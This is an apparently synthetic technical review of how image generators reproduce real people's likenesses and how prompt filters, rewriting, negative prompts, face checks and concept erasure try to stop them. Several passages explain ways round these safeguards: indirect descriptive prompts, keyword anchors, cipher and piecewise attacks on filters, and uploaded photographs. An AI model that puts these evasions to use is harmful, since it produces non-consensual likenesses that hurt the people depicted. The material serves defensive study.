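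Even a name won't produce the likeness of someone who hardly appears in the model's training data. *NAMESAKES* (2026) introduces a dataset of 1,269 public figures, from very famous to obscure by Wikipedia page views, and pairs each name with a similar-looking altered one. Generators often reproduce celebrities accurately, but for unfamiliar names they make up a plausible face from demographic hints. An indirect prompt about an obscure person should likewise produce a stranger of roughly the right age and background.

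Across all the categories Hoag and colleagues tested, the generators refused the more popular subjects only 1.2 times as often as the less popular ones, even though a list of forbidden names would naturally start with famous people. The occurrence rate rose with popularity by considerably more. But a language model had drawn up both lists of subjects from memory, so even the "less mainstream" ones were probably fairly well known.

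### Which words bring out a character?

Research on fictional characters has looked more closely at which words in a prompt produce a likeness. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 50 popular characters, mostly on an open generator called Playground v2.5. When given the characters' names, it drew about 30 of them recognisably. It also drew Mario consistently when the prompt was just "videogame, plumber". They use the term "indirect anchoring" for cases like this, where a generic word or phrase (the anchor) is enough to steer the generator towards a particular character.

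The researchers compared several ways of predicting which keywords would act as anchors. The best predictor was how often a word appeared with the character's name in the captions of LAION-2B, a public collection of pictures with captions. Counts from text-only collections predicted less well, which supports the idea that the link forms when words and pictures appear together in training. Prompts made of five of the best keywords generated about 20 of the 50 characters, almost as many as 60-word descriptions did.

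Random misspellings of a name, however, usually stopped the model from drawing the person or character. With one letter replaced, Playground v2.5 drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three replaced it drew one. The actress in Verma and colleagues' study was an exception, because the text encoder encoded the two spellings of her name almost identically. A list of forbidden names therefore needs to include common misspellings, but not every possible one.

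### Rewriting the request

A service can also rewrite a risky prompt and still generate an image. He and colleagues imitated DALL·E 3's rewriting step by giving GPT-4 a slightly changed version of instructions that users had extracted from OpenAI's system. The extracted text may not match the original exactly. Under these instructions, GPT-4 should replace a fictional character with a different one that has a different colour, hairstyle or other defining feature. For a real person, it should keep the gender and build, change a few other details, and replace revealing titles, so that "president" becomes "politician". If the text is genuine, OpenAI had already recognised that a title can identify someone.

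He and colleagues tested the rewriting only on characters, where it reduced the number of recognisable ones from about 30 to 14. Rewriting can fail when it replaces a name with a description that identifies the character just as well. Mario's rewritten prompt, for example, asked for a sturdy middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Rewritten prompts that still produced a recognisable character contained an average of 0.67 of that character's five strongest caption keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that did not.

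To avoid this, Yang and colleagues propose training the rewriter with feedback from the images its prompts produce, though they did not test the idea. A program would generate an image from each rewritten prompt, check it for the celebrity's face, and reward the rewriter when the face was absent. The rewriter could then learn which innocent-looking words still lead to a likeness.

He and colleagues got better results by combining rewriting with a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain. In the usual implementation, the negative prompt $n$ takes the place of the empty caption in the guidance formula:

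$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,n)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,n)\big]$$

The difference in brackets now points from the unwanted concept towards the requested one. If the negative prompt is empty, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance, as *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) notes.

The formula may also explain why a negative prompt does little by itself when the user has typed the name. If $c$ and $n$ are both "Mario", the bracket is zero, which leaves only $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, the generator's normal estimate for Mario. In the experiment, putting the character's name in the negative prompt lowered the count only from about 30 to 24. Once the rewriter had removed the name from the request, the same negative prompt lowered the count to about 8, and adding ten of the character's keywords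 to the negative prompt lowered it to about 4.

This combination also worked on other generators. The count fell from 33 to about 2 on Stable Diffusion XL and from 34 to 2 on DeepFloyd IF, but only from 28 to 11 on the video generator VideoFusion. The pictures still contained the general subject the user asked for, such as a cartoon mouse, at least as often as before. *Guardians of Generation* (2025) also proposes protection through guidance, because even indirect prompts can accidentally produce protected content.

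When a user describes someone without naming them, the service must work out who is meant before it can put the name in a negative prompt. He et al. tested whether a language model could tell 200 descriptions of characters from 200 ordinary prompts. It caught 93.7 percent of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of the ordinary prompts. A second detector, which compared each prompt with a database of descriptions, did slightly worse.

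These are good results, but most requests to a real service have nothing to do with protected characters. Suppose one request in a thousand does. Out of a million requests, the language model would correctly flag about 940 and wrongly flag about 33,000. A service that refused every flagged request would turn away about 35 innocent requests for every correct refusal. Using the flag only to add a negative prompt would do much less harm to innocent users, since someone who asked for a plumber may be happy with one who isn't Mario. The false alarm rate might also be higher in practice, because the ordinary prompts in the test were unlikely to raise copyright issues and did not include deliberate lookalikes.

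### How far do characters resemble real people?

A superhero wears much the same costume in every picture, so a brief description of it can identify the character even if the face is wrong. Actors are harder to identify this way because their clothes, hair and age change from one photograph to the next. The difference was large in the Sony AI results, where Hoag and colleagues found recognisable content for 47 to 48 percent of the longer appearance descriptions and keyword lists about superheroes and villains, but for only 7 to 8 percent of those about celebrities. The superhero prompts were also refused more often, at 15 percent compared with 4 to 6 percent for the celebrity prompts.

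Two examples show the same contrast. Each was tried on all fourteen generators with two direct and two indirect prompts. Of the 56 attempts at Wonder Woman, 15 ended in a refusal and 40 produced a recognisable character. The 56 attempts at a well-known film actor led to only 7 refusals, but also only 19 recognisable images.

Success rates for characters therefore probably overstate how easily a description of a real person's looks will produce their likeness. They may better predict the results of prompts that describe a person's achievements, because mentioning an office or a famous film can lead a generator to a particular politician or actor, much as mentioning a red cap can lead it to Mario.

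The difference could also make rewriting more effective for real people. A rewriter that has to preserve "a plumber from a video game" keeps much of what identifies Mario. If it replaces a politician's title and drops the country and the dates, little remains to identify the person. But a user may have a legitimate reason to ask for a particular office in a particular country, and the rewriter would then remove part of what they wanted. The character experiments can't show how often either would happen.

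### Can a filter judge meaning at all?

A better language model would make a better filter, but there are theoretical arguments that no filter can judge meaning reliably. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about systems that produce text. It distinguishes checks on form, such as whether a text contains a listed word, from checks on meaning. A check on form gives a definite answer but is easy to get round, so companies use language models to judge meaning.

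Glukhov and colleagues base their argument on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, no procedure can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. They argue that because a prompt can contain a program, no filter can correctly decide for every prompt whether the result would be acceptable. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and accept limited inputs. It applies even less to an ordinary image generator, which runs for a fixed number of steps. A company can always find out what a prompt produces by generating the picture and looking at it, although that is an output check rather than a prompt filter.

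A second argument concerns disguised outputs and does not require unlimited memory. Suppose a forbidden text remains forbidden in cipher as long as the recipient can decipher it. Any harmless-looking text could then be a forbidden text in some cipher, so without information about which ciphers the user knows, a filter would have to forbid everything or allow everything. The attack requires a model that can carry out whatever transformation the user asks for, and the user must then undo it. The argument also covers pictures in principle, but the attack is much more elaborate than leaving out a name.

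Glukhov and colleagues also point out that users can request harmless pieces separately and assemble them into something forbidden. This is less of a problem for identity restrictions, because they protect the face, and generating an anonymous body or an empty room doesn't help a user produce that face.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter that runs much faster than the language model it protects can't tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computing to solve. They construct a model that solves a puzzle hidden in the prompt and follows the harmful instruction inside. They acknowledge that this model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that the weakness is general.

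The obvious remedy is a filter as capable as the model it protects. For an image generator, that filter can be a language model that can identify public figures from descriptions as well as the generator can, but cannot draw them. This weakens an objection from Ball and colleagues, that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, because a company would still need the generator to make pictures.

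A proof that some prompts will always get through doesn't show that many people will find them. Glukhov and colleagues accept that better detection can make a system harder to bypass. They compare the problem to computer security, where engineers control access and monitor users to reduce risks they can't eliminate.

A rough calculation shows how much that might help. Suppose an indirect prompt produces a likeness in 20 percent of attempts, as Imagen 4 did with descriptions, and a filter catches 93.7 percent of such prompts, as the language model did for characters. A user would need about 79 attempts on average, instead of 5, to get a likeness. If the service also suspended accounts after five refusals, only about 6.5 percent of users who kept trying would get one before losing their account.

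The calculation treats each attempt as independent, which makes the filter look better than it is. A determined user learns from refusals, can open another account, and can reuse any wording that worked once. The calculated protection is much more realistic against someone who tries two or three times out of curiosity, or who never meant to depict a real person.

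## What do checks on uploaded photographs and finished images add?

An output check can compare the finished face with photographs, whatever words led to it. This resembles the face verification that researchers use, except that the software has to try everyone on a list of protected people. Write $f$ for the features of the generated face and $g_i$ for those of the $i$-th of $N$ people on the list. The check blocks the picture when

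$$\max_{1\le i\le N}\; s(f,g_i)\ \ge\ \tau$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a threshold that the company chooses. The prompt does not appear in the formula, so a name, a misspelling and a description all face the same test.

A company can also have a vision-language model judge the picture without stored photographs, using the scene as well as the face. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a monitor of this general type, a multimodal model trained to reason about content policies. Google's list of filters does not explain how its celebrity checks on prompts and finished images recognise anyone. But the two checks have separate error codes, so a tester could in principle count how often the image check catches what the prompt check missed.

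OpenAI has published counts of this sort for forbidden images in general. It ran 3,112 prompts designed to break its rules, and a grading model classified 685 of the resulting images as violations. The prompt check caught 529 of the 685 (77.2 percent), the image check caught 598 (87.3 percent), and at least one of them caught 658 (96.1 percent). The image check caught 129 of the 156 images that the prompt check missed, or 83 percent. If the two checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 20 images, but both missed 27. A request that got past the prompt check was only slightly more likely than others to get past the image check.

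The checks did worse in "thinking" mode, in which a reasoning model works on the request before image generation begins. The prompt check caught 47.8 percent of the forbidden images, the image check 76.9 percent, and the two together 87.5 percent. OpenAI had trained this mode to turn harmful requests into harmless ones, so only 6.7 percent of its images broke the rules, compared with 22 percent in the ordinary mode. The forbidden images that remained may have been harder to catch.

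These figures cover sexual content, violence and everything else OpenAI forbids, so they don't show how well the image check recognises real people. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports results for a category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. Depending on the model, between 1.5 and 1.7 percent of the adversarial prompts in that category led to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. The rate for Images 2.0 was 2.1 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The category also includes religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards, so the rate for real people alone could be quite different.

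### What a list of faces costs

A check that relies on a list protects only the people on it. To protect everybody, a company would have to collect and safely store everybody's facial features, including those of people who have never used its service, which would create a privacy problem. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from using its services for face-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. A company could avoid the consent problem by letting people add themselves to the list, but somebody whose classmate or former partner wants to embarrass them may not know that the list exists.

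A longer list also blocks more innocent pictures, because each added person is another chance for a false match. If each comparison independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly matching an invented face, a check against 5,000 people would block about 5 percent of invented faces, and a check against 100,000 people would block about 63 percent. The company could reduce these errors by raising the match threshold, but that would let more real likenesses through.

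The calculation treats invented faces as random strangers, which may be too optimistic. *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a writer's use of Gemini to design characters for stories. The invented women kept resembling film actresses, and requests that reused the pictures sometimes failed with vague safety errors. Once, the writer uploaded a photograph of a friend seen from behind and asked Gemini to turn her round. Gemini gave her an actress's face, then refused for a while to work with the image. A reply blamed filters meant to prevent deepfakes and said that generic requests for beautiful women often produce faces like those of actors who are common in the training data. This is one user's account, and the error messages did not confirm the cause, but it is what one would expect if the generator tends to produce famous faces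 and the filter recognises them best.

A face also doesn't show whether the person agreed to the picture. Xerost, a developer, reported in *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter* that Google's video service rejected a photograph of an artist before generation began. Xerost said the artist and their agency had signed a licence covering AI-generated video. A company has to verify licences as well as faces to let such cases through.

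Courts have considered more than facial similarity in disputes over likeness. Bariach and colleagues discuss a man who sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that put his back tattoos on a model whose face was not visible. The court held that a jury should decide whether the picture identified him well enough. A face matcher would miss the tattoos. In another case, a singer sued a clothing company over a model who resembled her and wore a similar hairstyle and clothes. Bariach and colleagues conclude that viewers determine what counts as a likeness, and that no single objective trait does.

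All of these burdens fall on companies that run a service and their customers. Someone who runs an open model on a private machine can skip the output check.

### What the companies allow

A recognisable picture of a real person is only a failure if the company meant to prevent it. OpenAI tried to block every picture of a public figure in its DALL·E generators. When it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) announced that the company would no longer block pictures of adult public figures, though those figures could opt out. OpenAI still sought to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, as well as erotic, hateful and certain violent images of anyone.

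Jang (2025), the company's head of model behaviour, explained that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" to protect, so it would let anyone the model could depict opt out. This spares the company a difficult decision but leaves the people depicted to find out about the opt-out and ask for it.

Jang also argued that broad refusals have a downside that companies tend to overlook, and OpenAI's own tests support this. In conversations written by people trying to defeat the safeguards, the prompt and image checks avoided forbidden output 95.5 percent of the time and unjustified refusals 94.1 percent of the time. Adding refusals by the chat model raised the first figure to 97.1 percent but lowered the second to 85.6 percent. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, the second figure fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent,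 so the extra refusals mostly affected people whose requests were close to what the rules forbid.

OpenAI's rules, in force since November 20, 2026, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An obvious cartoon of a president may be acceptable under this rule even though a fake news photograph is not. A face matcher alone can't apply the rule, because both pictures may match the same person.

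OpenAI has set stricter conditions for uploaded photographs. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent. OpenAI required users of its video app, Sora, to declare that they had consent from the people in their photographs, according to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). It also tried to block public figures unless they had enrolled their own likeness, so Sora was opt-in while still pictures were opt-out. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026. A declaration of consent gives the company grounds to punish users who lie, but doesn't by itself prevent them from uploading photographs without consent.

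Google's celebrity checks are not a general ban either. Google's *Enum ProminentPeople.Known* documents a setting that lets developers allow or block prominent people, and the default is to allow them. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes an "adults only" option for its Imagen generators as including celebrities. This may be why Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused so few celebrity prompts in the Sony AI benchmark. If so, Google's policy allowed the resulting pictures, and they don't show that a filter failed.

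Uploads to Imagen also go through safety filters, according to Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, and Google limits image editing in Gemini to adults, according to its *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*. But in a 2025 test, Digital Camera World found that Gemini applied its restrictions on a public figure inconsistently between written requests and photographs. People can use a Google form to complain about misuse of their likeness, but not to have content removed or to report pictures made with another company's tools.

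xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, made its best-known promise after a scandal in January 2026. As *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports, X, the social network on which Grok runs, said that Grok's account there would stop altering pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users in all countries. For generating new pictures of real people in such clothing, the company promised a block only where the pictures are illegal. Neither promise covers an ordinary picture of a public figure in a suit.

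Some companies also mark generated pictures so that others can identify them later. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes signed metadata and invisible watermarks at OpenAI, watermarks at Google, and a case study of Adobe's use of provenance metadata. In one case, Google's watermark detector helped expose a faked photograph of a senator in hospital. But a screenshot can strip the metadata, and these marks don't prevent the likeness from being generated.

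### When the user supplies the face

A text prompt can only reproduce a face that the generator has learned, but a user who uploads a photograph supplies the face, so the generator need not have learned anything about the person.

The simplest case is inpainting, in which the user selects part of a photograph and the generator redraws only that part. If the face lies outside the selected area, the generator can replace the clothes or background, but the person remains recognisable because the face's original pixels are unchanged.

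An adapter can instead carry a face into an entirely new picture. IP-Adapter, one of the techniques Bariach and colleagues mention, turns a photograph into embeddings and adds a second cross-attention calculation for them:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K',V')$$

The first term is the usual one, in which $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt. In the second, $K'$ and $V'$ come from the photograph through separate matrices, and $\lambda$ sets the photograph's weight. Concept erasure that rewrites $W_K$ and $W_V$ changes how the generator responds to words but does not change the matrices for the photograph.

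Newer generators accept photographs directly. According to Wu and colleagues, Google's Nano Banana Pro takes up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent across pictures. Qwen-Image 2.1, whose weights anyone can download, takes up to ten. Wu and colleagues point out that a user can therefore place the same real person in a series of invented scenes, so several consistent pictures are weak evidence that an event took place.

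Brief fine-tuning puts the face into the weights. DreamBooth continues the generator's training on a few photographs of one person, paired with a label, until the label produces that person's face. LoRA does this more cheaply. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$B$ and $A$ contain far fewer numbers than $W$, so users can save them as a small file and pass it on. Bariach and colleagues describe Civitai, a website where people share customised models under tags that include "Celebrity".

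This matters most for private people, because being absent from the training data protects them only from text prompts. When a user uploads a private person's photograph, a prompt filter may find no name to block, and erasing the link between the person's name and face wouldn't help because the generator never learned it. The person is also unlikely to be on the list that an output check uses.

Checks that don't depend on who the person is are more useful for people who aren't famous. A service can check whether an uploaded picture shows a real person, whether that person looks like a child, and what the user wants done to them. OpenAI now analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together to detect malicious edits. This needs no database of faces, so it could protect a schoolteacher as well as a film star.

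In 2025, OpenAI built a classifier that sorted uploaded pictures into those with no photorealistic person, those with a photorealistic adult and those with a photorealistic child. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to pictures in the child group. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, the classifier found 97 percent of the photorealistic children, but one in five pictures that it put in the child group belonged in another group. It correctly labelled only 78 percent of the photorealistic adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit photographs of themselves.

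Checks on the requested edit work best when the edit is harmful no matter who it depicts, such as removing someone's clothes. They work less well when the edit looks ordinary, such as putting a person at a party they never attended, because the service can't tell whether the user is that person, a friend with permission, or someone faking evidence of an alibi or an affair.

### Altered photographs in 2026

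The largest known case involved this use of existing photographs. In late December 2025, Grok apparently began granting many requests to modify pictures that other people had posted on X (Fortune, 2026). Users asked it to undress women and children or to put them in sexual poses. Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to separate estimates by *The New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Users did not need to name or describe the people because the photographs were already in the posts.

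The early weeks of this episode are poor evidence that a strong safeguard can be defeated, because xAI had built a mode for adult content into its image generator and Grok granted many of the requests when users asked directly. On June 11, 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that X and xAI had used people's personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. Wu and colleagues report that the companies agreed to quarterly reports and yearly independent audits, and that the commissioner reserved judgement on whether the new safeguards worked.

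By June, xAI had promised to prevent such pictures, so any that still appeared counted as failures. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that *WIRED* searched public Grok pages and found people still using Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, to make explicit pictures of celebrities. *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the investigation, reports that the journalists went through hundreds of public links and found dozens of pages with explicit material, some photorealistic and some obviously artificial. It also reports that other services refused some of the requests that Grok Imagine had accepted. After *WIRED* contacted the companies, some of the pages became unavailable and X deleted posts.

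The investigation can't show how often xAI's safeguards failed. Grok does not publish its pictures automatically, so the journalists saw only what users had chosen to share, and nobody outside the company knows how many requests it refused. Researchers told *WIRED* that undressing real people with Grok had become harder since January, and users of specialised forums were complaining about stricter moderation. Because xAI permits some sexual content, it has to distinguish invented adults from real ones, which is harder than forbidding all sexual images.

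Altered photographs can be harmful without being sexual. In *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, Harrison Dupré (2026) found numerous accounts on X that altered press photographs of celebrities to make them look ill, pregnant or unfaithful. Many were verified, so they could earn money from popular posts. The fakes were convincing because much of each original photograph remained. In one case, someone put a singer's face on a photograph of another woman and presented the result as a sudden change in the singer's body.

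Harrison Dupré does not identify the generators, so these pictures are not evidence that any particular company's safeguard failed. Some may have come from open models with no output check. A commercial service with a celebrity check could have recognised many of the faces, but a rule against nudity or violence would not have covered a picture of a thin singer holding a cigarette. A ban on misleading uses of a likeness would have covered it, but to enforce that ban the service has to judge whether viewers will take the picture for a real photograph, which may depend on a caption the user adds later on another website.

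## How is a person erased from a model's weights?

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that retraining a generator on filtered data can take a lot of computing time and still leave some of the unwanted content. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered for explicit images took 150,000 hours of GPU time, and the model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts on a standard set of test prompts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Concept erasure modifies the finished model instead, and many methods need only the person's name.

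### Reversing what the name adds

Gandikota and colleagues' own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from a statement about probabilities. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the base model produces a picture $x$, and $P(c\mid x)$ the probability that the name $c$ fits that picture. The erased model should produce a picture less often the better the name fits it:

$$P_{\text{erased}}(x)\propto\frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

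The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the fraction into a combination of two directions, one towards likely pictures in general and one towards likely pictures of $c$. A diffusion model's noise estimates, with and without the name, supply both directions, and the result is a training target:

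$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a frozen copy of the base model and $\theta$ is the copy being trained. ESD subtracts the bracketed term, which classifier-free guidance would add.

Suppose one of the thousands of numbers in a noise estimate is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.8 with the name, so the name adds 0.6. At strength 1, the target is $0.2-0.6=-0.4$. Guidance then amplifies the reversal. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the erased model's final estimate is $0.2+7.5\times(-0.4-0.2)=-4.3$, while the base model's would be 4.7.

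ESD makes its own training examples. The copy being trained partly denoises a picture for the name, and the frozen copy estimates the remaining noise with and without the name. An update then moves the first copy's estimate towards the target computed from those two estimates. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times.

ESD has two variants, which train different weights. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the model. ESD-u changes the remaining layers, which help to draw a thing whether or not the prompt mentions it. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it mainly from prompts that named him, while ESD-u also removed parts of it from other artists' styles. For a person, ESD-x should do less damage to images of other people, but the erasure is closely tied to the person's name.

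The target specifies what the model should move away from, but not what it should draw instead. Li and colleagues argue that this can send the picture in the wrong direction during the first denoising steps, before it looks like anything natural, and so produce artefacts. This may be one reason fewer than half of ESD-u's pictures contained a face after a hundred celebrities were erased.

### Putting something else in the person's place

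Ablating Concepts, another method from 2023, gives the model a destination. It trains the estimate for the name to match the frozen model's estimate for a broader concept $a$, called the anchor:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,a)$$

For an actor, the anchor could be "a man". If the estimate for "a man" in the example above were 0.5, the target would also be 0.5. A request for the actor should then return a plausible stranger. *All but One* (2023) reports that the effect spreads to nearby concepts, whereas ESD tends to turn the target into something unrelated. Somebody also has to choose the anchor, and Li and colleagues found no systematic way to choose one. When they replaced "cat" with "forest", simple pictures came out reasonably well but complex scenes became incoherent.

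Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates the new weights directly, without any training steps. It rewrites the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn embeddings into the keys and values that the picture draws on. Let $W$ be one of these matrices, $e_i$ the embedding of a name to erase, $g_i$ the embedding of its replacement, and $p_j$ the embedding of something to preserve. The new matrix $W'$ should minimise

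$$\sum_i\left\|W'e_i-Wg_i\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\left\|W'p_j-Wp_j\right\|^2$$

The first sum makes the name behave like its replacement, the second keeps the listed names as they were, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A problem of this kind has an exact solution:

$$W'=\Big(\sum_i Wg_ie_i^{\top}+\lambda\sum_j Wp_jp_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i e_ie_i^{\top}+\lambda\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

This method can erase one name while preserving another exactly, but its main risk is that it can also weaken names on neither list. In a small example, each embedding has two numbers and the matrix has one row, $(1,\,0.5)$, whose output measures how strongly a face appears. The name to erase is $(1,\,0)$, a name on the preservation list is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and a third person, whom nobody listed, is $(0.8,\,0.4)$. All three give an output of 1. If the erased name should give 0, the solution is the row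 $(0,\,1.25)$. The listed name still gives exactly 1, but the third person drops to 0.5.

Selective Amnesia draws on research into how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. It trains the model to produce a chosen substitute when given the name, and penalises changes to weights that matter for everything else. Forget-Me-Not, as *EMMA* (2025) describes it, pushes the cross-attention scores for the erased name towards zero during training, so the name no longer affects the image.

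These methods all worked fairly well on single objects. Pham and colleagues used them to erase ten kinds of object, such as churches and petrol pumps, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier recognised the right object in 77.9 percent of the base model's pictures. After erasure, the rate fell to 0.04 percent for Ablating Concepts, 0.2 for ESD, 2.9 for UCE, 3.9 for Forget-Me-Not and 10.6 for Selective Amnesia.

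### Steering the sampling instead

Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion pursue the same aim while leaving the weights alone. Unlike a negative prompt, Safe Latent Diffusion keeps the empty caption in the guidance formula and adds a separate term for the unwanted concept $n$. In simplified form, its estimate is

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\Big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,n)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)\Big]$$

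The full method varies $\mu$ across the picture and sets it to zero where the picture isn't heading towards the unwanted concept. If the user types the forbidden name, $c$ and $n$ are the same, and in the earlier example a $\mu$ of 2 and a scale of 7.5 give $0.2+7.5\times(0.6-1.2)=-4.3$, the same result as ESD. ESD in effect trains this kind of steering into the weights, so a user can't switch it off by deleting a line of code.

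Steering was also weaker in practice in Pham and colleagues' test. The classifier still recognised the object in 23.0 percent of pictures made with Safe Latent Diffusion and 28.6 percent of those made with a negative prompt.

### From one person to a hundred

A developer who takes requests from the public needs to erase many people from the model. Erasing them one after another can undo earlier erasures or make the model forget other things, and training on all of them at once makes the changes interfere with each other. *MACE* proposes a three-stage method, also called MACE, to solve this problem.

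The first deals with the words around the name. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so other parts of the prompt also contain information about the name. When the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" with the end-of-prompt marker's, the model still drew a puppy. MACE solves a least-squares problem of the same form as UCE's, but applies it to the neighbouring words. Their keys and values become what they would have been if the prompt had used a more general term instead of the name.

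In the second stage, MACE trains a separate LoRA for each person. The base model generates eight pictures of the person, and a segmentation program marks where the person is. Training then reduces the attention $A$ that the marked region $M$ pays to the tokens of the name:

$$\min\sum\left\|A\odot M\right\|^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two position by position, so only attention inside the marked region counts. MACE concentrates this training on steps 200 to 400 of 1,000, when little noise remains. At high noise, a portrait is a vague outline that could still become anyone, and changing the estimate there could affect images of everybody who shares the erased person's first name or surname.

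The last stage combines the LoRAs. A weighted average would dilute each of them, so MACE solves another least-squares problem to find a single matrix. For each erased name, this matrix should give the same output as that person's LoRA, and for protected text it should give the original output.

Li and colleagues compared MACE with earlier methods and with their own, called ANT, by erasing a hundred celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used only direct prompts. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which here measures how much the statistics of pictures made from ordinary captions differ from those of real photographs, so lower is better.

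| Method | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.5% | 93.9% | 14.0 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 92.2% | 90.8% | 14.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | 89.1% | 91.0% | 13.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 87.1% | 79.5% | 17.5 |
| ESD-x | 27.8% | 27.9% | 14.7 |
| ESD-u | 4.1% | 39.1% | 15.1 |
| UCE | 0.1% | 37.9% | 106.6 |
| MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% | 12.8 |
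| ANT | 4.3% | 88.1% | 11.7 |

Ablating Concepts and Forget-Me-Not had almost eliminated single objects, but they had little effect when used to erase a hundred people. ESD-x made the retained people as hard to recognise as the erased ones, so it had mostly damaged the model's general ability to draw celebrities. UCE suppressed the erased people most thoroughly, but it also spoiled ordinary pictures. Only MACE and ANT suppressed the erased people without doing much damage to the retained people or to ordinary pictures.

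ANT keeps MACE's separate LoRAs and its final stage, but trains the LoRAs differently. In the early, noisy steps, it preserves the name's normal effect so the picture can develop into a face. In the later steps, it reverses that effect, as ESD does. With the earlier numbers and a strength of 1, the target is 0.8 at first and −0.4 afterwards. Two further terms keep the model's estimate for an empty prompt unchanged. Li and colleagues also tried reversing the effect at every step without these protections. This lowered recognition of the erased people to 1.9 percent, but it also lowered recognition of the retained people to 77.9 percent.

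Several researchers worked on both ANT and MACE, so independent results are useful. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that after MACE was used to erase 50 celebrities, recognition was 3.3 percent for them and 84.6 percent for 100 other celebrities. But when MACE was used to erase 100 artists' styles, recognition of celebrities fell from 89.1 to 10.8 percent, though no celebrity was a target. Perhaps the set-up for artists protected other artists but not faces. A test that checked only other artists would have missed this damage.

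Tian and colleagues' own method works on the text encoder. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to find features that are active for an erased name and inactive for names to be retained. The method then turns those features down. In the test with 50 celebrities, the detector recognised none of them, while recognition of the other 100 stayed at the base model's 89.1 percent. But the researchers had trained the autoencoder on the names of those 100 people, so the result doesn't show how well the method would preserve celebrities whose names weren't in the training data.

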